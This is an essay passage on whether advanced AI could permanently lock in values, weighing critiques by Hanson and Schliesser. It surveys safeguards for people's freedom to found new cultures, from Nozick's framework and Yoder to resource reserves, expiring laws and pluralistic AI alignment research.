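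Secure borders alone would not produce this outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk* moves rather quickly from claiming that groups could hold their territory to claiming that their values would be locked in with it. In the 1960s, the people of Quebec changed their culture drastically within a decade without being conquered. Dividing up space would stop new cultures from forming only if each group could also fix its members' values or prevent them from acting on new ones, and if dissenters had nowhere to go. If the treaty had set aside some stars for newcomers, or let people leave with a share of their group's resources, the woman could still have founded her community.

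Still, groups would have reasons to make their values permanent. MacAskill asks whether people who could prevent a fascist takeover of their society would really leave the possibility open. Treaty partners might also press them to do so, since a neighbour whose values can't change is less likely to turn aggressive. A group that would otherwise let its children choose their own values might write a rigid constitution to reassure its neighbours.

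Some groups might also escape a settlement of this kind. If each of the hundred groups had an independent 0.007 per cent chance per century of opening up, about half would do so within a million years, and at least one almost certainly would. The people in a group that opened up could then make new cultures, but only inside their own territory. If one system instead enforced all hundred constitutions, there might be an even chance that no group escaped in that time, but a single failure could free everyone.

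### Do immortals change their minds?

Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. In his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, he observes that firms, cities and nations can live more or less indefinitely but often change their values greatly, and that people change theirs within a lifetime. He adds that software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age. He also sees no good reason to expect an AGI to keep its values where learning can't affect them.

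Firms and nations are weak evidence about an institution run by AGI, because they have to keep replacing their people, while an AGI institution could keep the same staff forever. A reader of Hanson's review notes that firms decay as founders leave and secrets get lost. Hanson's point that experience changes individual people is harder to answer, because those changes happen without anyone being replaced. Finnveden and colleagues accept that human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions, and that an AGI's might too. They rely on resets and votes among copies to correct any drift. Votes can remove mistakes that copies make separately, but if every copy finds the same bad argument convincing, they will vote for it.

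Even if Hanson is right about this, new cultures may be no safer. An institution whose values slowly changed might still be impossible to remove. Its subjects would live under different values every ten thousand years without ever having a say in them.

Hanson also doubts that one power could take over the world. He thinks this would require a single AI to become vastly more capable than everyone else very quickly, which he considers unlikely, and he worries more about the central regulators that MacAskill favours. He adds that even a power that took over Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are what is most likely to disrupt a lock-in over such periods, though this would not help anyone for a very long time.

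Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes.

### Was the glass ever molten?

Schliesser questions the idea that cultures begin soft and later harden. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he objects that MacAskill never offers a measure of how malleable a society is. MacAskill calls the present age molten, but elsewhere in the same book he describes it as homogeneous, with a single global culture. Schliesser also points out that the age of the Hundred Schools is known for its warring states. Renaissance Italy was also both inventive and divided. He concludes that the absence of empire helps many values to flourish, although he thinks they can flourish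 in peaceful societies too, for instance through an advanced division of labour or free speech.

China's later history gives him some support. The Han dynasty promoted Confucianism, but after it fell in 220 CE and the country broke up, Buddhism spread widely and Daoism revived, so a culture that had begun to settle became open to change again. But division can't be the whole explanation, because the Tang dynasty ruled a reunited China from 618 and tolerated many religions for a long time.

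Schliesser thinks MacAskill relies too much on technology as a cause and neglects institutions. Writing helped some ideas last for thousands of years, but it also let people express far more ideas. He adds that the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes most of the world's great powers will agree to set up a single institution and give it the means to defend itself. Expecting this of governments under the strain of climate change seems utopian to him.

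This is a fair objection to the idea that the world will choose one permanent ruler. It has less force against a frozen plural settlement, in which many powers coexist but none of them changes. Such a settlement could arise from a stalemate among powers that barely trust each other. If territory in space is easy to defend, each power could fix its own values without anyone else's consent. Schliesser's remedy, preventing empire, would not stop this, because a world without an empire could still be made up of a hundred small states that never change.

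### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test Hanson's doubt by letting copies of an AI learn from new material for years and comparing their moral judgements with those of an untouched original. If the copies drifted in different directions, a vote among them could correct most of the errors. If they all drifted the same way, or if resetting them left them unable to do their work, Hanson's view would be much more plausible.

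Even a perfect result could not establish the rates that permanence requires. As a rule of thumb, if nothing fails in n independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show that a system's escape rate is under 0.007 per cent per century, researchers would need about

3 / 0.00007 ≈ 43,000

centuries of operation without a failure. A million copies could provide that in a little over four years, but the copies would not be truly independent, and the test would miss any failure that appears only after a thousand years of learning.

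To test Schliesser's objection, scholars could record how quickly new moral teachings gained followers in many societies, comparing old traditions with young ones and united empires with divided regions. If traditions became harder to change as they aged, whatever the political situation, that would support MacAskill's picture. If they became harder to change under empires and easier to change when the empires broke up, Schliesser would have the better explanation. The same records could show whether peoples with secure borders changed their values more slowly than peoples under threat. If they didn't, dividing up space would threaten new cultures less than *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests, at least until somebody could design the next generation's values.

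The division itself would last only if defenders kept their advantage. Castles and trenches protected their owners well until attackers developed better weapons. MacAskill thinks the advantage could become permanent once nothing important was left to invent, but this is untested because nobody has yet attacked or defended a star system.

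## Safeguards for the making of new cultures

For people to keep founding cultures for thousands of years, somebody has to stop others from taking that freedom away. This requires at least one rule to stay fixed, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox.

A fixed rule need not restrict much. A law that lets every adult leave her community doesn't dictate what she should eat, believe or worship. But it matters a great deal what people fix, and MacAskill would sometimes fix attitudes. He argues, in a passage that Schliesser quotes, that if lock-in is coming either way, people should push to make open-minded and exploratory values last.

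It seems riskier to permanently fix an attitude than to fix rules about what people may do to one another. A strict monastery can obey a law that lets its monks leave, but it can't take an exploratory attitude to its own creed and remain the same sort of place. Permanent rules should still be few, because nobody can correct a mistake in them.

We can compare the candidate safeguards by asking whether each protects a stock (the cultures that already exist) or a process (people's ability to make new ones), who enforces it, how it fails, and what evidence there is that it works.

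### Nozick's many utopias

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described a framework for many communities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) recounts that he lists Elizabeth Taylor, Bertrand Russell, Socrates, Buddha and dozens of other people, and finds it incredible that one kind of life could be best for all of them. In his framework, people live in whatever communities they can persuade others to join. A minimal state, which only prevents force and fraud and enforces contracts, keeps communities from invading one another or holding members captive. A community may be a kibbutz, a capitalist town or a town built around one faith, and Nozick accepts that perhaps none would choose to be libertarian. He writes that "anyone may start any sort of new community" so long as it is compatible with the framework.

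This protects a process rather than any existing community, since no community has a right to keep its members. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that the framework allows diversity without requiring it. If everyone came to want the same life, only one community would remain, and the framework would still be working as intended.

Nozick calls a community ideal for its members if none of them would rather belong to another one that they think could last. Bader notes that people may also stay because they would lose too much by moving. If a family would gain 8 from living elsewhere but lose 10 by moving, it stays, and its town looks just like one where everybody is content. To solve this problem, a state might have to help people move, which is more than a minimal state does.

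The test also doesn't depend on how people came by their preferences, so a community that brainwashed its members into contentment would pass. Nozick also has a theory of individual rights, but he meant the argument about utopia to stand without it. If parents or AI developers can one day choose what the next generation wants, a hundred communities could pass Nozick's test forever without anyone starting a new one.

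Bader adds that counting satisfied preferences can even favour forcing people to stay in a community. If a community would collapse without one particular member, forcing her to stay would make her unhappy but give everyone else the life they want. Planners who want people to be able to start again elsewhere should therefore treat leaving as a right, even if fewer preferences are satisfied as a result.

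### Islands with no government over them

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks that Nozick's state itself threatens the communities it guards. The Natural Rights Libertarian blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* summarises his argument. A state that protects people's right to leave their communities has to collect taxes, which could ruin communities that produce little surplus. It also has to decide how easy leaving should be. In time it will offer its own way of life, and it will have the force to restructure society in its own interests.

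In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas proposes a society of societies that no single authority creates or controls. Communities tolerate one another and may be as illiberal as they like internally, but they may not enslave people or physically stop them from leaving. He bases this on freedom of conscience. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, retells Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Malaysia who has friends, family, skill and faith but has never examined his beliefs. Kukathas thinks the fisherman may have an interest in their going unchallenged. He also opposes special rights for minority cultures, so his archipelago doesn't guarantee the survival of any existing culture.

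Kukathas grants that genital mutilation and the physical oppression of women could continue on some islands, and that his order leaves children "at the mercy of their groups". Norton, who is sympathetic to the theory, worries that unless people can effectively leave their groups or there is some regulation, it could produce what one critic called a "mosaic of tyrannies".

Kukathas's suspicion of the guard resembles Hanson's warning about central powers, and planners should take both seriously. But without a guard, nobody in the archipelago can stop an island from seizing another or posting soldiers at its own harbour. Among a hundred islands over a thousand years, at least one will probably try. The blog post adds that orderly anarchy that keeps people's rights intact doesn't seem to exist anywhere today.

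### A free galleon

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander also imagines islands, but adds a strong government. A wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free galleon to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives start colonies that ban sexual deviancy, and other people start colonies where every film must have strong minority characters. Some dieters start one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge.

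A united government called UniGov stops the colonies from invading or polluting one another and from broadcasting to people who don't want to listen. It runs embassies where anyone can ask for free passage out of their colony. Every child takes a class about the other communities and learns where to find a UniGov representative. People who fit in nowhere can live in the capital, and anyone who gathers enough supporters gets a galleon to start a new colony.

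Unlike Nozick and Kukathas, Alexander provides for people who want to found a community as well as those who want to leave one, but his scheme needs a far more powerful enforcer. That enforcer, UniGov, would burn down a city that obstructed a departure. Alexander imagines that the colonies are still proud of UniGov, but he doesn't explain how they could replace it if that changed.

He also doubts that the idea would work today. There is no vast unsettled frontier, and hardly any Americans move for political reasons, even though the fifty states already differ in taxes, schools and crime rates. He thinks property, friends, family and jobs keep people where they are, which is Bader's problem of moving costs.

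Alexander has more hope for online communities, which people can start and leave easily. But according to *Cyber-Libertarian Exit* (2025), a paper by two law professors, all online communities above a moderate size tend to develop a bureaucracy to moderate content. So being able to leave easily doesn't guarantee variety in how people govern themselves, though two forums moderated in similar ways can still have very different cultures.

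### What an Amish teenager needs in order to leave

Wisconsin once required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish fathers took theirs out after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen, because they thought high school would draw them away from the faith. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that religious freedom entitled them to do so. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had not considered what the children wanted, and only one of them had testified.

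The ruling protects an existing culture. It helps Amish parents pass on their way of life by reducing what their children learn about other ways of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* gives the political theorist William Galston's four conditions for a meaningful right of exit. People must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free of brainwashing, and be able to take part in another way of life.

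An Amish sixteen-year-old easily meets the first condition, because she has neighbours who drive cars and watch television. She has more trouble meeting the last, because many jobs require a high-school diploma, which she probably won't have. Her church won't baptise her until she is old enough to choose, and people who leave before baptism generally avoid the shunning that stricter churches impose on those who leave afterwards. Researchers commonly estimate that about 85 per cent of Amish children join, but this figure doesn't distinguish those who like the life from those who couldn't manage another.

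One way to find out whether people stay in a culture because they can't afford to leave would be to offer leavers in some districts a year's rent and schooling. If departures rose sharply there, the cost of leaving must have been keeping many people in.

Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, show that a bare right to leave can amount to little. Kukathas describes Fatima, a village woman who is content to be a wife and mother, and counts her as free even if she doesn't know that she could leave. Baccarini and Perhat invent Meliha, who hates the same kind of life but has never heard of any other. Even if somebody told her of one, she would probably die on the journey or fail to cope when she arrived. Kukathas replies that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises a worker's wages gives him more to lose by quitting, and does nothing wrong. But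 a pay rise doesn't make the worker's other options worse, whereas Meliha's community has deliberately made her unfit for life elsewhere.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised a similar objection in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), arguing that the people with the best reasons to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger and soon have children they can't abandon. A woman may also love her religion and object only to how it treats women. If all she has is the right to leave, she must either accept the injustice or go into exile. Okin would rather give her more say inside the community.

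Somebody has to enforce these safeguards on behalf of children, and the enforcer may be worse than the parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has barred people under eighteen from mosques and kept Uighur children from using their own language in class. The government defends these policies partly as a way of keeping the children's options open. This defence would fail under a rule that lets the state add to what a child learns at home but not forbid the home culture.

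Nozick recognized the problem of children but did not solve it. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* suggests letting badly educated children sue their parents once they grow up, so that no ministry has to write a curriculum for everyone. But a woman in Meliha's position would first have to learn that courts exist, and any money she won would come years too late to replace her schooling. Alexander's compulsory class is more intrusive, but it is much more likely to reach her.

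### The right to found, and the means

Exit by itself only moves people between communities. If every dissenter in a world of a hundred cultures joins one of the other ninety-nine, the world still has a hundred cultures. Making a new one takes companions, somewhere to live and enough money to survive the early mistakes.

Michael Otsuka has proposed an archipelago that provides for some of this. According to Baccarini and Perhat, he would require every community, even a theocracy, to educate children for informed choice, and would not let new communities create unequal opportunities for welfare. Dissenters could move to uninhabited areas and set up their own societies. Baccarini and Perhat object that this arrangement would undermine itself. Good education makes members more likely to leave or change the community, so leaders who care about its survival will stop providing it. Outsiders must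 then force them to provide it, which turns the archipelago into something like an ordinary liberal state, the arrangement Baccarini and Perhat prefer. Their objection is convincing about education, but an ordinary liberal state doesn't usually offer people land to found new societies.

Governments have sometimes allowed new jurisdictions, like the charter cities that MacAskill favours, but charter cities depend on their host country. Honduras passed a law allowing largely self-governing zones in 2013 and repealed it in 2022, after many Hondurans objected that investors were taking over part of their country.

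In a smaller trial in 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, brought together about 200 people from groups interested in Ethereum, longevity, rationalism and AI to live in Montenegro for two months. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), he judges this experiment, called Zuzalu, a success, and says people from other new-city projects told him it had made them take culture more seriously. But it left open what should happen next. People who can go away for two months are also unusually free to experiment, so Zuzalu can't show how a farmer or a nurse would start a community.

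### Holding back a fifth of the stars

Under a treaty that gives each of a hundred groups 1 per cent of the reachable stars, anyone who later wants to found a community needs some group's consent. If each group took 0.8 per cent instead, 20 per cent would be left in reserve. A founder could apply to the reserve, and none of the groups could veto the application.

It matters how fast the reserve is paid out. If its trustees release 0.2 per cent of the total each century, it lasts

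20 / 0.2 = 100 centuries,

which is long by human standards but only the first hundredth of a million years. The trustees could lease resources instead. If each new community gets 0.01 per cent for ten centuries, the reserve can hold 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 communities at once, with room for 200 new ones every century, indefinitely. The price is that some thirty generations after the founding, the founders' descendants have to give up their home. If every community could renew its lease, the reserve would be full after ten centuries and would then shut out newcomers just as the original division did. Letting half of them renew would leave room for 100 new communities a century.

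The hundred groups might agree to this even though each would give up a fifth of its share. Any of them could split one day, and its own descendants might need somewhere to go.

Deciding who judges the claims is harder. If the judges require a new community to differ from existing ones, they have to decide how much difference counts, which gives them power over what a culture may be. If they require only a minimum number of members, existing groups can set up colonies and present them as new cultures. Minds that run on computers could also copy themselves to reach the minimum.

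The international rules for mining metal-rich nodules in the deep sea offer a partial precedent. An applicant proposes an area large enough for two mining operations, and the International Seabed Authority reserves half of it for developing countries. A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, has obtained exploration rights in reserved areas through a subsidiary that the Pacific state of Nauru sponsors. Nauru stands to gain, but the arrangement shows how outsiders can get access to a reserve through a partner who qualifies.

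A reserve can also turn out to be inhabited. The Homestead Act of 1862 offered settlers 160 acres of American land if they farmed it for five years, and much of that land had belonged to Native peoples. Alexander's undiscovered islands and Otsuka's uninhabited areas avoid this problem because they are assumed to be empty. Distant star systems might actually be uninhabited.

The least bad arrangement is probably to set low requirements for applicants and hold a lottery among those who meet them. The judges would have little to decide, but they would still have to count a thousand copies of one mind as a single applicant, at least until the copies had lived apart long enough to be different people. Nobody has tried anything like this for founding cultures.

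### Antitrust for civilisations

A reserve is no use if one bloc grows strong enough to take it. MacAskill's proposed cap on the population of any country and Schliesser's call to prevent empire are both meant to keep any bloc from becoming that strong.

A cap on each bloc's share of all resources guarantees a minimum number of blocs. If the cap is 10 per cent, there must be at least ten. This protects some of the conditions for making new cultures, but it doesn't ensure that any are made. A hundred unchanging cultures with 1 per cent each would comply for ever.

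The cap could also do harm by turning away people who want to join a culture that has reached its limit. Limiting territory and weapons would be fairer than limiting members, since a popular religion with no army doesn't threaten anyone's freedom to start another. A bloc could still evade the limit by splitting into nominally separate allies, as companies do to avoid antitrust law.

All the smaller blocs could have a standing agreement to resist any bloc that exceeds the limit, which would avoid creating the powerful central enforcer that Hanson fears. For several centuries, Europe's states used roughly this method to keep one another from building a lasting empire, but they fought many wars doing so.

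### Laws that lapse

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law should expire after nineteen years, because the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied that the end of each term would bring uncertainty and that people would lose the respect they feel for an old constitution. The case for Jefferson's idea would be stronger if AGI could enforce a rule faithfully for millions of years, because the officials enforcing it would not die or lose interest.

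An expiry date can let a minority end a treaty. Suppose a hundred groups can amend a treaty only if 75 of them agree. Any 26 can then block a change. If the treaty instead lapses unless 75 groups renew it, any 26 can end it. This would make a bad rule easier to remove, but it would be a poor way to protect the right to found new communities, because future founders don't exist yet and can't vote for renewal.

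The lock-in paradox needs different answers for different rules. The rights to leave a group and to found a new one should be very hard to repeal. Everything that divides the world among particular groups, including leases, borders and each group's constitution, should expire, so that living people have to decide whether to keep it.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023) support the general approach in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*. They observe that institutions that work tend to persist, and that early choices limit later ones. Since nobody can predict what people will need in the distant future, they suggest making institutions "better at getting better" through experiment and learning, instead of designing ideal ones now.

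Even a scheduled reconsideration may change little. New York asks its voters every twenty years whether to call a convention on the state constitution, and they declined in 1977, 1997 and 2017. They may have been satisfied, or afraid of losing what they had. A scheduled vote still gives people who want change a fixed date to organise for, and a ruler would find it harder to cancel a vote people expect than to refuse one that was never promised.

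### Staying to argue

People can change a culture from within by persuading its other members. French-speaking Quebecers transformed their society in the 1960s while staying in it, and the Quakers who opposed slavery persuaded other Quakers. Making it easy to leave can weaken this kind of change. If everyone who disagrees leaves, those who remain become more alike, and leaders may be glad to pay for dissenters to go.

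Okin's emphasis on voice therefore matters for creating cultures as well as for justice. A community shouldn't be able to take a member's home or children because she criticises it. But it must be able to choose its own priests and teachers, or it couldn't uphold any values of its own. Norton would allow communities much more control, including over speech and whom their members associate with, provided that everyone is educated and could earn a living outside. A dissenter could then join another community, but would find it very difficult to reform her own.

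Contact between communities needs a similar compromise. Alexander lets each colony decide how much information to admit. This might keep the colonies different enough to learn from one another, as partial connection did for the groups in the Montpellier game. But if leaders control all contact, members can't learn what else is possible, and Galston's first condition isn't met. The community could have the right to refuse loudspeakers and advertisements, while each adult keeps the right to travel, write letters and ask questions.

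An outside court would have to enforce both rights. It would fail if it let leaders treat every awkward question as contamination, or if it struck down so many limits that every colony ended up with the same songs and advertisements.

### Can an AI leave room for a value nobody holds yet?

The feedback loop between language models and their users could reinforce present values. EA Crux Project's *Values Lock-in* quotes a warning about "preference collapse", an extreme case in which minority preferences practically disappear.

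Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, want AI to follow values as they change. They trained 18 language models on historical texts, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to stand in for people of that century. Researchers can then test training methods on three tasks. In the first, an AI must keep up with the simulated people's values as the centuries pass, and in the second, it must anticipate the values of later centuries. In the third, the AI and the simulated people influence each other, and the AI scores well if the simulated people's values move towards those that people in later centuries actually held.

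ProgressGym's approach is better than training an AI once and leaving its values fixed. But it scores the AI against values from real history, so if the simulated people developed an admirable value that no real century held, the AI's score would not rise. Almost all the texts are also in English, so ProgressGym mostly leaves room for the changes that English-speaking societies happened to go through.

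Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people whose values differ. In 2024 a team led by the computer scientist Taylor Sorensen distinguished three versions. A model can set out the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever perspective a user asks for, or give each answer as often as some population would. The last version reflects existing opinion most faithfully, but it is the least helpful to founders of new cultures. If 100 people in a population of 100 million hold a new value, it would appear in one answer in a million. A model that adopts perspectives on request is more useful to founders, because they can describe their new way of life and ask for help thinking it through.

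In 2025 Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed treating lasting disagreement as normal. They would let communities customise AI systems to their own norms, keep adapting those systems and share control among many authorities. This approach would accommodate new communities if a small group could get a customised system as easily as a government can. Forethought's 2026 essay on viatopia doesn't specify what an AI model should do to help people reflect on their values.

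Researchers could test whether a model leaves room for new values by inventing a community with unfamiliar customs, describing it to the model in a few pages, and asking for advice on disputes the description doesn't cover. A model that reasons from the new customs would be useful to people founding a new culture. If it returns to familiar opinions instead, it would gradually lead them back to those opinions too.

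### Sorting the safeguards

The table runs from safeguards that protect existing cultures to those that protect the making of new ones. Archives are a backup in case the other safeguards fail, and they work only if people are still free to use what they find there.

| Safeguard | What it protects | Who enforces it | How it could fail | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archives | Stock, as a backup | Libraries and the communities themselves | Nobody is able or willing to revive what they hold | A few languages revived from records |
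| Exemptions for existing communities, as in *Yoder* | Stock | Courts | Children can't manage any other life | The Amish continue, for reasons that are hard to separate |
| AI that mirrors present opinion | Stock | Developers and regulators | New values hardly ever appear in its answers | Little beyond early tests |
| Limits on one bloc's share | Stock, and some conditions for the process | An alliance of smaller blocs, or a central power | Blocs split in name only, or the enforcer takes over | Antitrust law and Europe's balance of power, both indirect |
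| Exit with education and money | Process | Courts or an outside government | The right is unusable, or the state uses it to suppress a culture | Few people move for political reasons |
| Protected dissent and partial contact | Process | Outside courts | Leaders control information, or contact makes everyone alike | Experiments on technical problems |
| Expiry of borders, leases and group constitutions | Process | Voters and treaty members | People renew everything out of habit or fear | Scheduled votes such as New York's |
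| A right to found communities | Process | A host government or a treaty | The host withdraws permission | Honduras's zones and short trials such as Zuzalu |
| Resources held back for newcomers | Process | Trustees with little discretion | Existing groups claim them through proxies | Seabed mining areas, a distant comparison |
| AI that can reason from new values | Process | Developers and users | It pulls founders back to familiar opinions | Untested with new communities |
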